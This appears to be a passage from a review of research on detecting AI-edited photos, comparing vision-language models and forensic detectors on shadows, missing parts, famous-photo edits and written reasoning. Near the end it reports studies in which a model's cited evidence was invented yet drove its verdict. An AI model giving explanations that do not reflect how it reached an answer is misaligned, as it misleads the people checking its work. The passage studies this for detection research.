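More detailed instructions also help forgers. When Pu and colleagues described the expected physical result in the prompt, Qwen-Image-Edit's score rose from 58.3 to 68.0 percent, slightly above GPT-Image-1.5's score with plain requests. Qwen-Image-Edit's score for shadows rose only from 63.0 to 65.6 percent, and the model changed more of the surrounding photo.

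Software can do part of the inspection. In *LEGION*, Kang, Wen and colleagues (2025) trained a detector to outline and explain flaws in generated pictures, then used its output to correct them. They used the explanations to revise the prompt, or the outlines to select regions for an inpainting model to redraw, and could repeat the process. Sung and colleagues intervene earlier, with a system that lists the physical consequences of an edit and has a language model review the list before running the editor.

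### Satisfying every constraint at once

Defenders of scene reasoning reply with DARPA's asymmetry argument, that a forger has to get every detail right. The added man must be the right size for his distance, touch the pavement, cast a shadow in the right direction and be reflected in the shop window behind him. If a scene has 20 such constraints and an editor has an independent 95 percent chance of meeting each one, it has only about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of meeting them all.

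The argument is sound, but the number of constraints depends on the edit. Swapping the cat may involve only three, and the same editor would satisfy them all 86 percent of the time. A forger can also reduce the number by choosing a cloudy day, a plain wall or a crop that hides the man's feet.

Kamali and colleagues report that generated pictures are easier to recognise when the scene is more complex, as would be expected if more constraints lead to more errors. Their averages support this only partly. Visitors recognised 72.7 percent of generated portraits, 77.2 percent of full-length pictures of one person, 76.2 percent of posed groups and 73.4 percent of candid groups. Candid groups were the most complex scenes, yet they were almost as hard to recognise as portraits.

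Selection may hide part of the effect, because the researchers chose the most convincing pictures of each type and left the easiest ones out of this comparison. They also mention that pictures other than portraits were especially hard to produce without obvious flaws. The most convincing tenth of the pictures fits the argument better, since it included 16 percent of the portraits but only 3 percent of the posed groups. Complicated scenes therefore seem harder to forge, but a patient forger can overcome much of the difficulty.

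### Measurements that would settle the question

No study has yet measured how the share of flawed edits changes from one generation of image editors to the next under constant conditions. PICABench comes closest, but it counts questions instead of pictures. A better test would run the same ordinary photos and edit requests, including swaps and removals, through every major editor as it is released. For each request, it would keep one random version and the version that someone trying to deceive would choose from twenty.

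People who see only the finished pictures would then look for errors, with authentic photos mixed in to measure false alarms. Some of those photos could show the real result of the requested change. Sung and colleagues photographed such results for 151 sequences of edits, and *PhyEditBench* (2026) takes its reference pictures from real videos. Analysts would also measure shadows and perspective themselves, since viewers miss many errors in them. The main result would be the share of pictures with at least one confirmed error, reported separately for random and selected versions.

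The test would also need a sample of forgeries in circulation, because no benchmark can show how many forgers bother to select among versions. If the selected versions had no errors but circulating forgeries often did, scene checks would still catch careless work. If viewers found nothing wrong in the selected versions but measurements still showed conflicting shadows, that would strengthen the case for physical checks and weaken the case for judging pictures by eye.

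## Whether language models can see the errors

A vision-language model may miss a shadow that points the wrong way because its image encoder lost that information when it converted the picture into numbers. Or the numbers may contain the error, but the language model answers based on how such scenes usually look. Better prompts or a little fine-tuning can correct the answer in the second case, but they can't restore information that never reached the language model.

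### What captions teach an encoder

Training on captions does little to make CLIP encode the direction of the added man's shadow or the fact that he was added. Guo and colleagues argue that this weakness carries over to systems such as SIDA and FakeShield, in which a language model learns about forgeries from the output of a frozen CLIP encoder. If the encoder's output is nearly the same for an authentic photo and its forged version, the language model has little information for telling them apart.

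If Guo and colleagues are right, the encoder should register a dog's head on a person more easily than a misdirected shadow or a missing screw, because only the head would change the caption. Their own examples, a replaced cat and a person added to a parade, are plausible scenes, so they illustrate insensitivity to seamless forgeries rather than to scene errors.

A classifier might still be able to separate the two versions in these pairs, even though CLIP's numbers for them are over 96 percent similar. Suppose an encoder described each photo with four numbers, and gave (5, 5, 5, 0) for the original street photo and (5, 5, 5, 1) for the forgery. The similarity would be √(75/76), or 99.3 percent. But if the last number were 0 for every authentic photo and 1 for every forged one, a classifier that used only that number would never be wrong. Detection therefore depends largely on whether forgery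 shifts the numbers in a consistent direction across many photos.

Image encoders apparently do capture signs that an image was fully generated. Li, John and colleagues (2026), in *Forensic Reserve*, used only 5,000 labelled images to train a simple classifier on the output of DINOv3, an encoder that learned from images without captions. They left the encoder unchanged. On a benchmark of generated images, the classifier usually scored fakes above real photos, with an average precision of 91.9 percent. It was much worse at labelling images as real or fake, with a balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracies on real and fake images) of 68.9 percent. Adding small modules, with less than 0.2 percent as many trainable parameters as the encoder, raised this to 93.4 percent. Such modules improved all eight encoders they tested, including some trained on captions. Guo and colleagues' own detector,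 which starts from CLIP's weights, also suggests that the encoder is a usable starting point. These results may not extend to errors such as a wrong shadow, which may occupy only one corner of an image, because a generator's traces can cover the whole image.

### Ten violations in rendered scenes

*Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* tests scene errors directly. Its authors used rendering software to create 500 families of simple scenes, with spheres, boxes and cylinders in a room. Each family has one correct image and ten that each break one physical rule:

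- Four violations concern shadows. The shadow may point the wrong way, be missing, conflict with the shading on the object, or lack the dark line where the object touches the floor.
- Three concern reflections, which may be missing, at the wrong angle or of the wrong object.
- The other three are a highlight in the wrong place, an object that floats, and a distant object that covers a nearer one.

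The authors fine-tuned three vision-language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 300 of the families. The models had to say whether an image was physically consistent, name any violation, draw a box around it and explain it. The table gives results on 50 new families of the same type, in percent:

| Model | Verdict accuracy | Correct images recognised | Violations recognised | Macro-F1 for naming the violation |
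|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same answer | 90.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 1.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5 before fine-tuning | 88.4 | 2.0 | 97.0 | 1.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 98.4 | 85.8 | 99.6 | 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 98.6 | 85.1 | 99.9 | 67.8 |
| InternVL3.5 | 97.9 | 83.0 | 99.4 | 66.0 |

Verdict accuracy is misleading here because ten of every eleven images contain a violation. A program that always answers "violation" is right 90.9 percent of the time, and LLaVA almost always gave that answer before fine-tuning. Even the fine-tuned LLaVA, with an accuracy of 98.4 percent, wrongly flagged 14.2 percent of the correct images. At that rate, it would flag about 141 of the 990 authentic photos in the newsroom example.

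LLaVA was then tested on two harder sets. The first had new shapes, materials and lighting, but its violations were created in the same way as in training. The second looked like the training scenes and had the same violations, but these were created by a different method. For example, a program can misdirect a shadow by moving the light that casts it or by copying in a shadow from a second rendering. LLaVA had trained on only one method for each violation.

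| Test scenes | Macro-F1 for the verdict | Macro-F1 for naming the violation | IoU of the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same type as in training | 94.8 | 64.0 | 60.5 |
| New appearance | 86.7 | 52.4 | 50.6 |
| New method of creating violations | 77.9 | 40.8 | 41.7 |
| People, same type as in training | 96.0 | 82.0 | 74.0 |

Changing the method used to produce the errors is the best test of understanding, because the physical error stays the same. A model that had learned how shadows fall would still recognise a wrong shadow made by another method, while one that had learned to recognise the edge of a copied shadow would fail once that edge was gone. LLaVA's score for naming violations fell by 23.2 points when the method changed, twice as much as under new appearance. The model evidently relied heavily on by-products of the method. It still scored above the roughly 9 percent expected from guessing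 among the 11 labels, so some of what it had learned did transfer.

The size of the drop is less certain evidence because the study tested people only on the standard scenes, though it matched the area and strength of the violations across methods. If people also did worse under the new method, part of LLaVA's drop would come from the pictures being harder.

The labels may also overlap. In an earlier pilot, LLaVA never correctly named a shadow that conflicted with an object's shading, or a distant object that covered a nearer one. The paper says the model mistook these errors for a wrong shadow direction and a floating object, but its results contradict this, because LLaVA used those two labels only for images that had those errors.

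Training on rendered scenes prepared LLaVA poorly for real edits. On PICABench, which pairs edited photos with questions about physical effects, the fine-tuned model answered 38.6 percent of the questions correctly. Further training on 20,000 edited pictures raised this to 49.1 percent, about the same as the 50 percent expected from guessing on yes-or-no questions if both answers are equally common. However, LLaVA-1.5 dates from 2023. The paper doesn't give the other two models' results on PICABench or the two harder sets.

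### Checklists and grids

Larger models can judge photos zero-shot, and the wording of the question may affect how much they detect. Praharaj, Butala and colleagues (2025), in *REVEAL*, compared three prompts. The plain one asked whether the image was real or fake. The second had the model score the whole scene from 1 to 5 on eight points, including lighting, reflections, perspective and context. The third laid a numbered grid of nine cells over the picture. If the model found nothing wrong with the whole scene, it had to examine each cell. The table averages their accuracy figures over six collections of spliced photos, altered faces and AI edits, in percent:

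| Model | Plain question | Whole-scene checklist | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 73.3 | 72.5 | 67.7 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63.7 | 74.7 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 67.3 | 59.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 48.8 | 58.2 | 52.8 |

The checklist helped three of the four models by about 9 to 11 points, so they could detect more than the plain question had shown. It didn't help GPT-4.1, which had scored highest with the plain question. On the AI edits, the grid beat the checklist for only one model, LLaVA, and by one point, although Praharaj and colleagues recommend the grid for local edits. Dividing a picture can also hide an error that involves several parts of it. In one example, GPT-4.1 recognised a pasted rubber duck from mismatched light and perspective when it judged the whole scene, but found every cell of the grid consistent.

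The models did worst on the copy-move forgeries in COVERAGE. With the checklist, GPT-4.1 was right 47 percent of the time and called almost everything authentic. Nothing in those scenes is implausible, so this result is weak evidence of how well the model can detect errors. FakeShield, which was trained on forgeries, averaged 94 percent over the six collections. All four general models are now well behind current ones.

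### General models against specialised detectors

*VendorBench-100* compares a wider range of systems. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026), in *VendorBench-100*, gave the same 100 images to seven general models, five commercial detectors and 24 open ones. They chose difficult images, including face swaps, frames from generated videos and photos retouched with a phone's AI tools. Since 79 of the images are fake, calling everything fake gives an accuracy of 79 percent. They therefore ranked the systems by the Matthews correlation coefficient:

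MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of fakes detected, FN the number of fakes missed, TN the number of authentic images labeled authentic, and FP the number of authentic images labeled fake. A perfect detector has an MCC of 1, and one whose answers are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of about 0. Gemini detected 41 of the 79 fakes and correctly labeled 20 of the 21 authentic images, so its MCC is (41 × 20 − 1 × 38) / √(42 × 79 × 21 × 58), or 0.39.

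| System | Type | Fakes caught | Authentic images passed | MCC | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | Commercial | 98.7% | 85.7% | 0.88 | 97.9% |
| Reality Defender | Commercial | 83.5% | 90.5% | 0.65 | 89.0% |
| Gemini | General | 51.9% | 95.2% | 0.39 | 70.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | General | 35.4% | 100.0% | 0.32 | 79.1% |
| DRCT | Open | 35.4% | 90.5% | 0.23 | 86.6% |
| GPT | General | 22.8% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 62.1% |

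The median MCC was 0.32 for commercial detectors, 0.20 for general models and 0.06 for open detectors. Most general models rarely flagged authentic images but missed most of the fakes. GLM-5.2 was the exception, flagging all 21 authentic images. Its standard version is text-only, so it may not have received the images.

Claude's AUC of 79.1 percent means that its probabilities contained more information than its verdicts. A lower threshold would have caught more fakes, but with some false alarms. The test is too small to make fine distinctions, because one authentic image counts for almost five percentage points. Also, 78 of the images are at most 256 pixels wide and high, and such a small size can hide both visible errors and pixel traces.

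Scientific figures are a different challenge, because few people know what a stained tissue sample should look like. *AEGIS* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 25 generative models to forge microscope images, medical scans, charts and other academic pictures. Asked whether an image was authentic, partly edited or fully generated, GPT-4.1 was right 66.3 percent of the time, Gemini 3 Pro 64.4 percent, GPT-5.1 51.0 percent and people 44.2 percent. Many of the forgeries therefore contain nothing that people readily recognise as a sign of forgery, partly because reviewers had discarded 29 percent of the generated images for poor quality.

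Specialised detectors had the easier task of choosing between authentic and forged. AIDE had the highest accuracy, 79.5 percent, but its macro-F1 of 44.7 percent suggests that it labelled nearly every image forged. DDA, with 74.2 percent accuracy and a macro-F1 of 67.1 percent, is a better example of what these detectors can do.

Image generators make visible errors in lettering. Gemini 3 Pro identified whether the text in a figure was AI-generated with 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 76.1 percent for people. The language models were much weaker at localization, and the best placed its box correctly in 52.4 percent of cases. When Zhang and colleagues blurred, compressed and resized the images, specialised detectors got much worse but the language models stayed fairly stable, as would be expected if the language models rely more on visible content than on fine pixel traces.

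### Newer models and the bias towards "real"

Newer models don't always do better at telling real images from generated ones. In *Beyond Generation* (2026), a study of AI-generated faces, GPT-5.2 did best of six models, with an average accuracy of 78.8 percent across seven image generators. Gemini 3's faces were the hardest to detect, and the six models caught only 50.4 percent of them on average. General models had also done little better than guessing on the instruction-based edits of Nguyen and colleagues.

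In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), GPT-5.5 accepted more than 99 percent of real clips as real but flagged only 2.9 to 4.4 percent of generated ones, an extreme example of a bias toward answering "real". When asked to rate how suspicious the clips were instead, it still tended to give fakes higher ratings than real clips. A low detection rate can therefore come from a high threshold for calling something fake. It can also come from pictures or clips with no visible error, so these tests can't establish how often a model misses an error that is there.

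### Missing parts

Removing an essential part of an object, such as a kettle's spout, guarantees an error. For *MissingBench-Verified*, Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026) made 452 such edits to real photos and kept the originals for comparison. In October 2026, they gave the images one at a time to nine models released that year and asked whether the part was clearly visible, hard to see or not visible.

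The nine models answered 94 to 100 percent of the questions about the originals correctly. On the edited photos, they recognised that a part was missing in only 40 to 70 percent of cases. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70.1 percent, Claude Sonnet 5.5 54.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol 46.9. All nine failed to notice the same 73 missing parts. Three people who didn't know which photos had been edited were right 97.6 percent of the time, although their answers had also helped decide which edits to redo.

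A detector normally faces a harder task, because nobody tells it which part to check. But "not visible" is a different answer from "forged", and a model might have noticed something odd without being asked about the part. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked five of the models to list every part they could see. The ranking stayed the same, and the models still listed the removed part in 20 to 49 percent of the edited photos.

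Models corrected only some of their wrong answers when given outside evidence. After a model answered, Luo and colleagues showed it a simulated report that an object detector had not found the part, and asked it to reconsider. Between 44 and 85 percent of the wrong answers remained. The report was always true, so the result doesn't show how the models would treat a false one.

Luo and colleagues examined a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to find out where the error arises. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal representations separated edited from original photos with an AUC of 89 to 94 percent in almost every layer, while the model's immediate answers reached only 82 percent. Telling the model to act as a careful inspector and work step by step raised the share of missing parts it reported from 29.4 to 45.6 percent. The model may therefore contain the information needed to detect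 the errors but use it poorly when answering.

But the classifier may have detected that the picture was edited rather than that a part was missing. When it received only the numbers for one region of the picture, it did as well with a region far from the missing part as with the region where the part should have been. The experiment also covers just one small model, and the internal numbers of the other nine aren't available.

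### Famous photos that contradict a known fact

World knowledge should help most when an image shows a well-known event. For *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited famous photos, film stills and paintings to make 1,359 forgeries that each contradict one fact. In one, George Orwell, who died in 1950, attends the 1986 World Cup final. They also made 148 control edits, using the same editor on the same kinds of images but adding only something neutral, such as an unknown bystander.

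None of the 36 models flagged the controls much more often than it flagged authentic images, so they were hardly using the traces left by the editor. But they flagged many of the factual contradictions. This is good evidence that language models can use knowledge to detect forgeries. The studies of tool-using systems lacked this kind of control.

The models often failed to use what they knew, however. Bao and colleagues asked them to check the people, objects and period against their knowledge. Gemini 3.8 Flash then flagged 80.5 percent of the edits and passed 88.2 percent of the originals. But it identified what had been changed in only 55.1 percent of the edits. GPT-5.6 flagged 61.0 percent and identified the change in 36.0 percent. (The maximum here is about 90 percent in practice, because a tenth of the edits are controls.)

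Objects that didn't belong were much easier to identify than people who didn't. Without the instruction to check, Gemini identified 79.2 percent of the objects, such as a jet airliner in a print from 1900, but only 27.5 percent of the people. When asked the matching questions in text, such as whether a named person could have been at an event, the three strongest models answered at least 80 percent correctly, so they probably failed to recognise many of the inserted faces.

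Recognising a famous photo can even make a model miss a forgery. Bao and colleagues replaced a public figure's face with an invented one in 132 images. When Gemini judged whether these images were authentic, it named the person whose face had been replaced in 74.2 percent of its answers and detected only 53.0 percent of the forgeries. When shown only the face, Kimi-K3, a large open model, distinguished the new one from the original in 55 of 119 cases. It still called the full photo authentic in 63.6 percent of those 55 cases, basing its verdict on the familiar scene.

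Bao and colleagues tested this explanation on other forgeries by cropping away the familiar composition and supplying the event and date in a caption. Balanced accuracy rose for all 21 models that had recognised most of the scenes and detected at least a tenth of the forgeries. GPT-5.6 gained 7.6 points and Kimi-K3 gained 10.2, but Gemini, the best model in the study, gained only 0.2.

### Pairs that differ only in the error

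None of these studies tested the most capable models of late 2026. Those models may share the weakness, but a failure by LLaVA-1.5, or by a faster and cheaper model such as Gemini 3.8 Flash, doesn't prove that they do. The famous faces and missing spouts in these studies also differ from the shadows and reflections that are likely to be wrong in a forged street photo.

To settle the question, researchers could have an editor add the man to the street photo twice, once with a correct shadow and once with a wrong one, and regenerate the whole picture both times. Both versions would carry the editor's traces, so a model could tell them apart only by the shadow. Researchers could do the same with reflections, supports and the season of the man's clothes. They would need to create each error by at least two methods, to prevent the shortcut that LLaVA seems to have used. People would judge the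 same pictures.

The leading models would be given one picture at a time and asked, in separate sessions, whether the picture is authentic and whether the man's shadow agrees with those of the lamp posts. A model that judges the shadow correctly but calls the forgery authentic can detect the error but fails to check for it, which a checklist might correct. If the models misjudge the shadow too, rewording the question is unlikely to help much, and a separate program will have to measure the shadow for them.

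## Whether written reasoning improves the verdict

Written reasoning could help a newsroom that uses a forgery detector in three ways. It may make the verdict right more often, because the model has to examine details such as shadows, clothing and shop windows before it answers. It may help with forgeries from unfamiliar software, because a misplaced shadow is an error whichever program drew it. It may also let people check why the model reached its verdict. Evidence for one of these benefits isn't evidence for the others. For example, a model can give accurate verdicts and invent its reasons afterwards, or base its verdict on stated reasons that are false.

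Results from other systems are mixed. ForgeryVCR was three to six points less accurate with written reasoning than without it. Qwen3-VL-8B, however, detected more missing parts when researchers prompted it to inspect the photo step by step. REFORM gained about three points from being trained to write rationales, although it can produce verdicts without writing any.

### Finding the forgery before explaining it

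In SIDA and FakeShield, a language model takes part in detecting the forgery. Guo and colleagues gave it only the explanation to write. In the first stage of their system, an image encoder learns from labelled forgeries to classify the photo and to guide SAM in drawing the outline. In the second stage, a language model of 13 billion parameters receives features computed from the whole photo and from the outlined region alone:

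visual features = 0.5 × CLIP(whole photo) + 0.5 × CLIP(outlined region)

It then writes the explanation, which can't affect the verdict because the verdict already exists.

On SID-Set, the first stage was 99.7 percent accurate, compared with 94 percent for SIDA. Guo and colleagues also trained the system on other collections and measured its outlines on eight datasets, where its average IoU was 47 percent. The larger version of SIDA, which they retrained on the same images, averaged 38 percent. FakeShield, which they re-ran from its released weights, averaged 34 percent, though FakeShield's paper reports 39. SIDA did better on AI edits, with an IoU of 53 percent compared with the system's 47.

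This comparison shows that a good verdict doesn't need a language model. It is weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps, because SIDA doesn't reason before giving its verdict either. Knowledge from captions may also still help, since the first stage starts from CLIP's weights, which were learned from captions. To measure what that knowledge contributes, Guo and colleagues would have to start the same encoder from weights learned without captions.

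The finished outline did seem to help the explanations. Fifty people compared the output for 40 images. They preferred the new system in 65.2 percent of judgments and SIDA in 11.3 percent, but they saw outlines and texts together, so some of those preferences may reflect a cleaner outline. GPT-5, which scored the texts separately, gave the new system 2.4 out of 5 and SIDA 1.7.

The explanations are formulaic. In the samples that Guo and colleagues published for an inserted bartender, a zebra and a jockey, the explanations from both systems and the reference texts all cite flaws in the lighting, edges, resolution, shadows and boundary. Guo and colleagues argue that their language model can reject a wrong outline instead of inventing evidence for it. They tested this only by slightly enlarging or shrinking the outlines that the first stage had drawn, which left the text almost unchanged. A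 better test would be to outline something unaltered, such as a pedestrian who was in the original photograph.

### One small model, trained with and without reasoning

Nguyen and colleagues tested the effect of reasoning more directly. They trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on the same 27,846 images each time, half of them edited with Nano-Banana, and changed mainly what it had to write. In the table, a "full answer" gives the verdict, the boxes, the type of edit and its likely purpose. The reasoning is a short list of claims about visible evidence, most of them with the coordinates of a box. Figures are AUC in percent:

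| What the model writes | Nano-Banana | Qwen-Image-Edit | DALL-E 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict and boxes | 93.1 | 66.9 | 48.0 |
| Full answer | 92.7 | 69.3 | 48.0 |
| Reasoning, then full answer | 53.1 | 53.4 | 52.6 |
| Reasoning, then full answer, after reinforcement learning | 57.1 | 58.1 | 54.7 |
| Full answer, then reasoning | 65.3 | 61.1 | 54.9 |
| Full answer, then reasoning, with a reweighted loss | 87.2 | 64.3 | 50.9 |

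Reasoning before the verdict lowered the model's score on Nano-Banana's edits by about 40 points, to near the level of guessing. The full answer without reasoning scored almost as well as the verdict and boxes alone, so the extra fields did not cause the drop. The drop is also too large to be chance, since two more training runs changed the result by at most 1.2 points.

Checking the training texts made little difference. A variant without box coordinates in its reasoning reached an AUC of 57.7 percent when trained on claims that a second language model had confirmed, and 55.2 percent when trained on the claims as first written.

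### How the first claim settles the verdict

A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on those before it. In the training texts, claims about edited photos came with boxes, while claims about authentic photos seldom did. The model learned this pattern. It answered "edited" 96.5 percent of the time when its first claim cited a box, and "authentic" 98.9 percent of the time when it didn't. The verdict was therefore nearly settled after the first claim, and the remaining claims agreed with it.

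The model had little basis for that first claim, where it cited a box for 19.8 percent of the edited photos and 12.9 percent of the authentic ones. By the time it reached the verdict, it always gave its answer a probability above 99 percent. With scores this extreme, AUC is roughly the average of the accuracy on edited photos and the accuracy on authentic ones. These were 20.3 and 86.9 percent, which average 53.6 percent, close to the measured AUC of 53.1.

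Among the images that this model called authentic, the version that writes only a verdict and boxes still separated edited images from truly authentic ones with an AUC of 92.7 percent, so the photos contained usable evidence.

Writing the answer first avoided the problem but recovered only 12 points. Nguyen and colleagues suspected that the verdict counted too little in training, which normally gives every token (a word or word fragment) equal weight. The verdict is one of about 288 tokens when reasoning is attached, but one of 62 in the full answer alone. They therefore gave the answer half the weight, and AUC rose to 87.2 percent. This was a single run, and the new weighting also changed how much short texts counted relative to long ones, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. The reasoning can't have produced this accuracy, because the model writes it after the verdict.

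The experiment also puts reasoning at a disadvantage. The version that gives only a verdict and boxes relies largely on the trace Nano-Banana leaves over the whole image, which reasoning about details such as a shadow or a sleeve cannot describe. This version caught 58.5 percent of the edits labelled as having no visible evidence and 60.3 percent of the others. The reasoning-first model did better on obvious changes than on other edits. It reached 75.3 percent on edits that turn a photo, or a person in it, into something like a painting or a cartoon, although its training had included no such edits, but the model without reasoning reached 92.4 percent on them.

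### Reinforcement learning without sample explanations

Udayanga and colleagues gave their model no explanations to imitate. They used group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that became well known through the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. For each training photo, it works as follows:

1. The model writes eight different answers. Each contains some reasoning, then a verdict, and a box if the verdict is "edited".
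2. A program gives each answer 1 point if it has the right format. An answer that correctly calls a photo edited also earns the IoU of its box. One that correctly calls a photo authentic earns a fixed amount, w. A wrong verdict earns nothing extra.
3. The program compares each reward with the others in the group: advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes the words of above-average answers more likely and those of below-average answers less likely, with a limit on the size of each change.

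Suppose the model writes only four answers about the street photo. Three call it edited, with boxes whose IoU is 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and one calls it authentic. Their rewards, in that order, are 1.6, 1.4, 1.2 and 1.0, with an average of 1.3 and a standard deviation of about 0.22. The advantages are therefore about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3. Because the third answer's advantage is negative, training makes that answer less likely even though its verdict is right.

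The program does not score the reasoning itself. An answer that wrongly cites a shadow as evidence of forgery but boxes the man gets the same reward as one that gives the true reason. Good reasoning raises the reward only if it leads to better verdicts and boxes. w must also be set carefully, because if it is too high, a model can get easy rewards by calling every image authentic.

Udayanga and colleagues applied this to the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. The table gives detection accuracy in percent, on test sets with equal numbers of edited and authentic images:

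| Test set | Before training | SIDA | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSplice | 56.7 | 60.9 | 84.2 |
| MagicBrush | 54.5 | 80.8 | 95.1 |
| FFHQ-FM (altered faces) | 53.6 | 55.4 | 59.0 |
| SD_inpaint | 52.4 | 62.7 | 85.0 |
| Average | 54.3 | 65.0 | 80.8 |

Localization barely improved on earlier systems, with an average IoU of 26.4 percent against 26.3 for FakeShield. In the same paper, SIDA had the highest pixel F1 on all four sets. However, some of the F1 scores are lower than the corresponding IoU, which is impossible when both are computed on the same outlines, so the two measures must cover different images or follow different rules.

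### Why the two studies disagree

Udayanga and colleagues compared their model with its untrained version and with other researchers' detectors. They didn't train a version that answers without reasoning, so the gain could come entirely from the 97,000 training images and the rewards. Nguyen and colleagues did compare versions trained with and without reasoning, but they used a model that had first learned to imitate ready-made explanations.

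Nguyen and colleagues also used far less reinforcement learning. Their model produced 8,000 answers, four for each of 2,000 prompts, while Udayanga and colleagues' model produced about 3.1 million if every image went through all four rounds of training. Nguyen and colleagues also started from a model whose first claim decided the verdict. Its reward for correct verdicts stayed close to chance throughout training. The model only learned to answer "edited" more often, which raised the share of edits it caught from 20.3 to 47.2 percent and the share of authentic photos it wrongly flagged from 13.1 to 34.7 percent.

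Model size probably matters less. In a shorter comparison, Udayanga and colleagues multiplied detection accuracy by IoU to score each model. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 13.6 percent, and the 7-billion-parameter version scored 13.8 percent.

The test images may explain more of the difference. All four of Udayanga and colleagues' test sets come from collections that also supplied training images. That can't be the only advantage, since FakeShield had trained on two of these collections and still scored about 50 percent on both. The images may also have contained shortcuts. Nguyen and colleagues point out that every edited image in MagicBrush carries DALL-E 2's watermark in the bottom-right corner, which they cropped off before testing. Udayanga and colleagues mention resizing the images but not cropping them. A model that had learned to spot the watermark could detect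 nearly every edit without finding the altered region. Udayanga and colleagues' model had 95.1 percent accuracy and an IoU of 14.1 percent on MagicBrush, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

The controlled comparisons, including ForgeryVCR's, count against reasoning before the verdict, but they mainly test models trained to imitate texts written by a model that already knew the answer. None of these studies includes a controlled test of reasoning learned from rewards alone. Such a test would need to train two versions of one base model with the same rewards on the same watermark-free images, one that reasons first and one that answers at once. A third version could write irrelevant text of the same length, to check whether the content of the reasoning matters. A similar test could compare the leading models of late 2026 with their reasoning switched on and off,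 without further training.

### Unfamiliar forgeries

Nguyen and colleagues' reasoning-first model scored about the same on all three editors, but only because it was close to chance on each. On Qwen-Image-Edit, it scored well below the versions without reasoning. On DALL-E 2, it scored slightly above them, but that lead means little because its three training runs ranged from 46.0 to 53.8 percent.

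Reasoning text seems more useful as training material. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReAlign*, first used GRPO to train a language model that explains whether an image is real or generated. They collected its explanations, had experts correct them, and put "This is a real image" or "This is a fake image" in front. They then trained a small detector built on CLIP with two objectives at once. It had to match each image with its own explanation, much as CLIP learned to match pictures with captions, and it had to classify the image:

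total loss = matching loss + 8 × classification loss

Once trained, the detector needs only its image encoder and a small classifier. It writes nothing.

Huang and colleagues tested their detector on images from five generators it had not been trained on, including Seedream and GPT-4o. It reached 97.1 percent accuracy, compared with 81.1 percent for AIDE, the best earlier detector. The language model that had supplied the explanations reached 96.4 percent while writing out its reasoning. A reasoning model can therefore do well on unfamiliar generators, but Huang and colleagues did not train a version without reasoning, so it is unclear whether the reasoning was responsible.

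For the small detector they did vary the text. The table gives accuracy on the same five generators, in percent:

| Text matched with each image | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Label sentence and reasoning | 97.1 |
| Reasoning alone | 96.9 |
| None (classification only) | 93.7 |
| Label sentence and ordinary caption | 91.6 |
| Label sentence alone | 91.3 |
| Ordinary caption alone | 88.3 |

Reasoning text added 3.4 points over classification alone, while captions lowered accuracy, so the content of the text matters. The test with label sentences is less informative than it looks, because the matching loss treats every other image's text as a mismatch. With only two possible sentences, about half of those "mismatches" are identical to the correct text, so training pushes an image away from its own label.

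The gain resembles REFORM's, but ReAlign's images are all either authentic or fully generated. It is unknown whether the benefit extends to edited photos, such as a real street scene with a man added. Researchers could test this by training the same detector on edited photos with and without reasoning text, then evaluating it on edits from several tools not used in training.

### Explanations computed from the edit

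If training texts contain invented evidence, one remedy is to have software compute the evidence instead. Nguyen, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *EditSleuth*, did this for 257,725 edits made with Nano-Banana. Their software compares each edited photo with its original, measures where and how much it changed, and fills the results into a template with six steps:

1. The instruction given to the image editor.
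2. The location and size of the changed area.
3. The strength of the change and how compact the area is.
4. The type of edit.
5. The flaws that this type of edit typically leaves.
6. A difficulty score.

Anyone can check the measured statements against the files, but the statements are only as accurate as the measurements. The fifth step is general knowledge about a type of edit, and the template marks it as such with words like "typically".

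A model trained on correct texts may still give incorrect explanations. A newsroom has neither the editing instruction nor the original photo, so the model has to guess values that the software could calculate from them. EditSleuth acknowledges this but doesn't measure how far the guesses are from the true values.

The team also compared two versions of a model with 2 billion parameters, one trained to write all six steps and one trained to give only short labels. The test used 528 MagicBrush edits and no authentic photos, so it measured how well the models described an edit, not whether they detected one. The short-label version identified the type of edit in 37.1 percent of cases and the six-step version in 22.5 percent, partly because software couldn't extract an answer from many of the longer texts. Among readable answers, the six-step version still did worse on the type of edit (33.4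 against 39.7 percent) and location (37.2 against 42.2), and did better only on difficulty (40.8 against 33.1). The reference labels are rough, since they were assigned by simple rules that put 44 percent of the edits under "other". The comparison provides no evidence that accurate training texts make the answers more accurate.

### Whether the verdict depends on the stated reasons

Nguyen and colleagues checked whether their reasoning-first model really used the evidence it cited. They took images that the model had called edited, removed one region, filled the gap from its surroundings with a simple non-generative method, and asked again. The table gives the share of verdicts that changed to "authentic", in percent:

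| Region removed | Edited photos | Authentic photos wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None (image only saved again) | 16.7 | 13.1 |
| Random region of the same shape | 36.9 | 36.6 |
| Region the model had cited | 76.6 | 67.6 |
| Region that was actually edited | 68.6 | – |

The cited region clearly affected the verdict. But removing it also reversed most of the false alarms, where the evidence was invented, so invented evidence was almost as decisive as real evidence. The model was also fragile. Resaving an image reversed about one verdict in six, even though it changed the pixels by only 0.05 grey levels on average.

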